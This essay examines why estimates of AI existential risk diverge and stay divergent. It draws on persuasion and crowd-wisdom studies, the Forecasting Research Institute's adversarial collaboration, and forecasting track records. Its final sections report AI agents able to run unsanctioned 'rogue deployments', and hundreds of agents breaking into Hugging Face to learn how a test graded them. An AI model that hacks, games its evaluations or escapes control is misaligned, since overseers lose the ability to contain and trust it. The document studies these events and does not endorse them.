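A single exposure to arguments about AI risk has a modest effect, which is easier to compare across studies as a likelihood ratio. The average rise in the AI Impacts poll, from 24% to about 25.3%, multiplies the odds by 1.07. At Harvard the factor was about 1.3 for the whole audience and 1.6 for the newcomers. Even the newcomers' odds rose by less than the doubling that the sceptical post allowed for all the general arguments together. One talk or article can't explain why some people put the risk at 90% and others below 1%.

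People in concerned or optimistic communities hear their side's arguments for years, however, and small factors multiply. What happens then depends mostly on whether later exposures work as well as the first. Here a listener starts at 10%:

| Effect of each exposure on the odds | After 1 | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.07 every time | 11% | 13% | 30% |
| Multiplied by 1.3 every time | 13% | 29% | 95% |
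| Multiplied by 1.6 at first, with half the effect each time after that | 15% | 22% | 22% |

In the last row, the second exposure multiplies the odds by the square root of 1.6, and so on. Hearing only reassurance would divide the odds by the same factors.

The Harvard results support the last row, since the lecture had less effect on people the more they already knew. Kestin and Soares also found that, before the lecture, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who had heard a little. This supports the last row too, because if every exposure had raised estimates as much as the first, the people who had heard a great deal should have started with much higher ones.

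That comparison may hide some of the effect of reading, because people who know little about AI risk and still go to an evening lecture on it are probably more worried than most. Many of those who knew a lot had presumably heard the objections too. Over the years, a community also produces new arguments as well as repeating old ones, and each new argument can affect people when they first hear it.

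Nobody has directly measured the effect of hearing one side for years. That would require randomly placing people among those who are concerned about AI risk or those who are optimistic and following them for a long time, but people choose their own friends and employers. These experiments all exposed people to arguments for an hour at most, usually with no colleagues or friends watching.

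## Whether estimates follow the group

People who spend years in a group that is worried or optimistic about AI hear its arguments. They also learn what their friends and colleagues believe and how those people treat anyone who disagrees. Either could change their estimates of the risk, even without a new argument.

*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons for following a crowd. People may defer to others because they think the others know more, or they may conform because opposing the crowd makes them uncomfortable. Deference can improve an estimate if the others do know more, but conformity can improve it only by luck.

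Deference is easy to find in discussions of AI risk. In one online thread, a commenter assumed a 50% chance that advanced AI would turn out badly. Another asked whether the figure came mainly from other people's beliefs, and the commenter said yes, because those people seemed to make reasonable arguments. The questioner replied that averaging their published estimates would give something closer to 30%, and the commenter agreed that 40% might have been better, although neither had said anything new about AI.

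### Hearing someone else's number first

In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) studied what happens when people hear another person's estimate before making their own. They asked 120 students at the University of Waterloo to date 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. A third of the students, the advisers, simply guessed. Another third saw an adviser's guess before making their own, and the rest saw it only afterwards. Everyone then gave the probability that the true date fell within a set range around the adviser's guess.

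| | Guessed first | Saw the adviser's guess first |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the adviser's guess | 46 years | 12 years |
| Average confidence in the adviser's guess | 48% | 53% |

Both groups had the same information by the time they rated the adviser, so they should have been equally confident. (Both were far too confident, since the range contained the true date only 18.5% of the time.) Koehler and Beauregard think the adviser's guess had influenced what students took to be their own opinion. The students then noticed how close the two guesses were and treated this as confirmation.

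A later experiment with 88 students supports this explanation. Students who had seen the adviser's guess had to say what they would have guessed without it. Their answers were typically 22 years from the adviser's, compared with 57 years for students who hadn't seen it. When the researchers controlled for this closeness, the difference in confidence disappeared. In another experiment, asking students to rate how much the adviser had influenced them did not remove the effect.

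The adviser was a stranger whose approval nobody needed, so a number can spread through a group without any social pressure. A newcomer who hears that thoughtful people put P(doom) at 20% and then settles on 15% may sincerely believe they worked it out alone. If ten newcomers do this, their answers may be mistaken for ten independent estimates.

The effect on confidence was small, at 3 to 6 percentage points across the three experiments. Few students have firm views about when the Ming dynasty began. People tend to give their own opinions too much weight, and Koehler and Beauregard suggest that unnoticed influence could partly correct for this and sometimes make estimates more accurate.

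### When estimates converge

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues gave 144 people simple estimation tasks and tested what happened when they could see others' answers and revise their own. The answers moved closer together and people grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. The range of answers also became a worse guide for outsiders, because the truth now tended to lie near its edge.

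Suppose the true answer to a question is 700, and five people guess 200, 350, 500, 650 and 800. Their average is 500. If each of them then moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 350, 425, 500, 575 and 650. An outsider could easily conclude that the answer lies between 350 and 650, which is wrong. The average hasn't moved, because its error depends on both the individual errors and the spread of the guesses:

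(error of the average)² = average of the squared errors − variance of the guesses

Before: 40,000 = 85,000 − 45,000

After: 40,000 = 51,250 − 11,250

The individuals are closer to the truth on average, but the group's diversity has fallen by exactly as much as its members' accuracy has risen. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* models larger groups and similarly predicts that sharing estimates helps individuals much more than it helps the group.

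Later work qualifies the result. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces an earlier experiment's findings with a mathematical model. In the model, social influence can help or harm, depending on how accurate and how varied the first guesses are. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, some experiments found large benefits and others found herding. In *Crowd control*, people estimating large quantities tended to guess too low, but they gave more weight to others' answers when those were higher than their own, which made the group more accurate.

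If the first guesses lean the same way, however, sharing them can make the group appear to agree on a value far from the truth. A community whose members all put P(doom) between 10% and 30%, or all below 1%, may therefore know less than its agreement suggests. Nobody can check these estimates against a known answer, as the experimenters could with theirs.

### Like-minded groups

Discussion can also move a whole group further in the direction it already leaned. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, talked with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

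*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that opinions within each group also became more alike, even when people stated them anonymously. This is evidence that people weren't just pretending to agree, since anyone who only wanted to please the group could have given their old opinion anonymously. But people in a group of liberals hear mostly liberal arguments, so the participants may have been responding to those arguments, as in the experiments on one-sided evidence, rather than to social pressure.

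Discussion doesn't always have this effect. The political scientist James Fishkin runs discussions in which participants receive materials on each issue. Sunstein (2000) conceded that Fishkin's groups do not systematically become more extreme, and attributed this to the unusual setting. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one case in which Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. They had learned, among other things, that these immigrants pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates.

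If organised discussion can change so many minds about immigration, one might expect it to bring people closer together on AI too.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade one another. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their views. The institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

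The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. To find the concerned participants, the researchers asked staff at Open Philanthropy for recommendations, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project.

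Participants received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned participants had no comparable course in scepticism, so the project tested whether sceptics would change their minds more thoroughly than it tested whether concerned participants would.

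| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The definition was narrower than the usual definition of P(doom). It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which billions of people live under permanent machine control.

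The median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 208 times at the end. The median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of only 1.2 in eight weeks, compared with 1.3 for the Harvard audience's average after about an hour. This difference is probably partly because the sceptics had already encountered many of the arguments during the tournament.

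Even the small movement owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the same reason, which was that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Another now thought it likelier that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A sixth increase only corrected a typing error.)

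### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged with or understood each other, or they might differ in what they expect by 2030, what they expect in the longer run, or their outlook on matters well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each side described its opponents' arguments largely as the opponents did. For example, the concerned knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned thought companies had strong incentives to be careless. The report's summary calls this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding, while its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" is more accurate, because some participants complained that the other side still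 misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

Expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was nearly 23 percentage points, by only about one point.

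Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% × 1% is 0.1%. People who are nearly certain must expect most news to leave them nearly certain. The concerned forecasters had more room to change their estimates, and most of the expected narrowing came from them becoming a little less worried if the dangerous abilities did not appear.

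Longer-run expectations mattered more. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the most powerful systems widely.

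The two sides nearly agreed when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI lowering average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Chance of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
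| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The figures are medians, so the periods need not add up to the total.)

The concerned and the sceptics still disagreed about extinction, with median estimates of 12% and 0.02% that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100. But the sceptics took the subject seriously, giving AI a 30% chance of doing terrible harm. Several said their own figures were worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

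### Trust in long arguments

The fourth explanation is a difference in outlook about what counts as good evidence. The concerned were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments predict the future well, and wanted evidence of AI systems actually doing dangerous things. One sceptic said that theories usually fail in practice unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics.

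Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves. Sceptics also thought several things would all have to happen for humans to go extinct, whereas the concerned thought the same about survival.

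A disagreement of this kind could persist through any amount of discussion about AI, and it could also come from the groups people belong to. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, for which past frequencies are often a good guide. AI safety researchers work in a field that began with theoretical arguments about machines nobody had built. Each group may reward the style of reasoning that suits its work, and may also attract people who already reasoned that way. Rosenberg and colleagues mention training, personality and social incentives as possible causes but do not try to separate them.

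### When peers change their minds

Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say their estimates of catastrophe had halved.

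| Event by 2030 | Who answered | Chance of the event | P(catastrophe) if it happens | P(catastrophe) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Sceptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Sceptical | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |

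The median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2 during eight weeks of argument, but would rise about tenfold if superforecasters became worried. The median concerned participant's odds would fall to about a fifth of their current level if alignment researchers became less worried. The same news about alignment researchers would not change the median sceptic's odds. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so the effect would depend on why they had changed their minds.

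These questions were stronger than the others, but an answer would give the median member of each group only 1% to 2.5% of the information they would get from learning whether AI causes a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks deference explains these answers better than conformity. If a group of careful forecasters became 12 times as worried as they were in 2022, something alarming would probably have happened, and anyone who trusted their judgement should take notice. This is plausible, but someone who only wanted to agree with colleagues would give the same answers. The institute leaves separating the two explanations to later research.

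Even when people simply defer to others, two groups' estimates can stay different if people choose whom to trust partly by their conclusions. In the same online thread as the 50% estimate, another commenter reported listening only to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures, and could think of nobody like that who put the risk below about 10%. The questioner pointed out that this rule works much like the argument filter, since people who think the risk is small have little reason to demonstrate that skill.

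### Loyalty or outlook

Spending 80 hours with the other side did not move people much, which counts strongly against one-sided exposure as the whole explanation for their disagreement about AI, at least for people like these. The result is weaker evidence about newcomers, because the researchers chose both groups for their strong disagreement, and the sceptics' estimates had stayed below 1% throughout the 2022 tournament. Anyone whom the other side's arguments had already persuaded, even partly, would not have qualified.

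Group loyalty could explain why so few participants changed their estimates. They knew which side they had been recruited for, and they went back to the same friends and colleagues afterwards. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI rather than the sceptics' arguments. But the concerned participants didn't behave as if their group had approved a single number. Their estimates ranged from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end, so two months of contact did little to narrow the range. The group might still tolerate any estimate high enough to show concern.

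A deep difference in outlook fits the results equally well. Someone who gives little weight to theoretical arguments will not change their estimate much after hearing 80 hours of them, however independent-minded they are. The answers about peers also fit this explanation, because people reasonably trust those who share their methods.

Participants' own accounts of what would change their minds can't settle whether their estimates follow the group. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs because of the political response. On a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% in a more careful forecast that took about an hour.

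A better test would tell all the forecasters that their peers' estimates had changed, but give the reasons to only a random half. Some forecasters would then report their new estimates privately and others in front of their colleagues. If they changed their estimates mainly in front of colleagues, that would suggest conformity. If they changed them just as much in private, deference would be the better explanation. Comparing the forecasters who saw the reasons with those who didn't would show how much the arguments contributed.

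## What forecasting records say about each side

If a group has distorted its members' judgment, the distortion may also affect forecasts that can be checked. Nobody can check a P(doom) yet, but people on both sides have predicted test scores, prices and discoveries, and some of those outcomes are now known.

Sceptics have often appealed to forecasting records. A commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that if a complicated case for doom fails to persuade smart people chosen for their accuracy, it is probably not good enough. This is a good reason to trust superforecasters over AI experts only if the superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI.

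### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI and other dangers. They could earn money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together, which show that the experts were more worried in general:

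| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Pressure from friends in AI safety would not by itself make someone more afraid of nuclear war, but a generally gloomier outlook would, and so might effective altruism, which takes all of these dangers seriously. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

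The experts may also have been unrepresentative of their colleagues. About half dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably more open to strange ideas than their colleagues are.

### What had come true by 2025

In September 2025, the institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

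| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. But all four happened because language models improved faster than expected. Any single result favours the experts by a factor of only two to four, and the combined evidence probably favours them by a factor much closer to that than to 65.

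The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate. This looks like a general habit rather than a prejudice about AI.

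Predicting no change is usually accurate. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that does this, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public.

Accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk. This counts against the idea that either side is bad at forecasting, but the test was weak. Only some of the questions concerned AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future while disagreeing about extinction. When both sides give the same forecast, the outcome can't show which is the better judge.

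A commenter on the tournament pointed out that two sources with strong recent records, Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that anyone with high estimates, as he had, would be quick to notice this pattern.

### Faster than almost everyone expected

The pattern continued after 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

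| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
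| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were bolder than most, but he had given the mathematics result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt did predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd chose which forecasts to score. He also had a reason to welcome the result, since critics had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he counts his own misses, and anyone can check the figures.

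Many concerned forecasters also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known forecast of when AI would match humans, centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of its assumptions have held up, but the date now looks about twenty years too late. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, has been more accurate. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

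This is hard to reconcile with the writer Casey Mock's claim that people concerned about AI risk have been wrong "nearly without exception", which Marcus quotes approvingly in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Mock's stronger complaint is that they failed to foresee how impulsive politicians would behave once they thought AI was powerful.

The sceptics have a better case on the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that AI has improved very quickly and says this makes the lack of job losses or faster growth more puzzling.

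### From speed to danger

A sceptic who underestimated how fast AI would progress should become more worried to the extent that their low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress. In the institute's later project with sceptical and concerned forecasters, one sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. The sceptics as a group gave a 7.6% chance of extinction or some other terrible outcome from AI before 2100, and 12% for the century after that. If they came to expect everything a century sooner, their pre-2100 figure would rise to roughly 20%.

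But the sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that AI systems might never want to. Solving mathematics problems earlier than forecast does not show that either view is wrong.

Company leaders have forecast the speed of AI progress well, but they also profit when investors expect rapid progress, so some of them might have made the same promises whatever the facts were. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that their forecasts were unbiased. A good record on speed also doesn't support a particular P(doom), since Amodei and Zuckerberg both run companies that are developing AI rapidly but disagree sharply about the danger.

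In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting. This doesn't work for extinction. Smaller disasters are easier to check and may reveal something about larger ones, so Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute now publish AI models' forecasts of losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. The models' forecasts for the loss of a tenth of humanity are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The institute's human experts estimated 0.3% and 2%, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

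Some alarming forecasts will also come due soon. The 272 experts who put 18 kinds of AI risk above 10% were looking only as far as 2030, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If none has happened by the end of 2030, those experts were probably too pessimistic. The result would be weaker evidence of this if the risks are closely linked, because the chance of at least one happening could then be little more than 10%. People may also disagree about whether one has happened, since the definition includes large-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

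### The events both sides chose to watch

The sceptical and concerned forecasters also gave probabilities in 2023 for events that might change their minds by 2030. Some of these have now happened or come close:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting | 25% | 1% | Not established, but closer |
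| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | Happened |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Close |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Unclear |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Has not happened |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | No large effect from AI yet |

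METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to an answer on the first event. METR tested the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

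That falls short of the event in the table, but AI has got further than most sceptics seem to have expected by now. If the event happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant would hardly change theirs, because they already expected AI to become dangerous in this way.

METR's evidence has some gaps. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and companies could remove private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions.

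In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to find out how a test was grading them. Hacking without instructions is on the forecasters' list of power-seeking behaviour, so one of the two conditions for the fourth event has been met. The other is that the developer tries to disable or destroy the system, and stopping a test would probably not count.

Several findings favour the optimists. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, though it also thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The agents that escaped were bad at hiding their tracks and did little serious harm. People also reacted quickly. Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that same week,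 according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Amodei later called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to it, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026). The bill and Altman's statement still fall far short of an actual slowdown.

The mathematics result was one of the biggest surprises of 2026, but neither side had expected it to matter much for existential risk. The sceptics had thought it more likely than the concerned had. Their median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median would be 20% instead of about 24%. US growth averaging 4% a year would not have changed either side's median. Much faster growth, with the world economy expanding by 15% in a single year by 2070, would have raised both. By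 the forecasters' estimates, the missing growth that puzzles Hanania has little bearing on extinction, though it is evidence against forecasts of early economic upheaval.

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They probably still trail superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Conditional questions matter most for finding out what would change someone's mind about AI.

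### Who has changed their mind

Some people have openly changed their forecasts of how fast AI will improve. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had from early 2024 to late 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate surprised METR's staff and led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

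Sceptics have conceded some points too. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter carried an essay on that summer's incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It concedes that their approach had paid too little attention to dangers during testing, relied too much on companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. It also argues that the incidents support their view that warning signs will appear before serious harm does. Narayanan and Kapoor had never offered a P(doom), so they had no figure to revise. When they reposted their 2024 essay that autumn as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they said the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

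Changes in P(doom) itself are much harder to find. The median among AI researchers doubled to 10%, but they answered in December 2024, before any of these incidents. The superforecasters from the tournament are due to give new estimates in 2030. The institute's expert panel last estimated the risk of catastrophe in May and June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in, so its next round on the subject should give a first sign of whether the incident changed experts' estimates.
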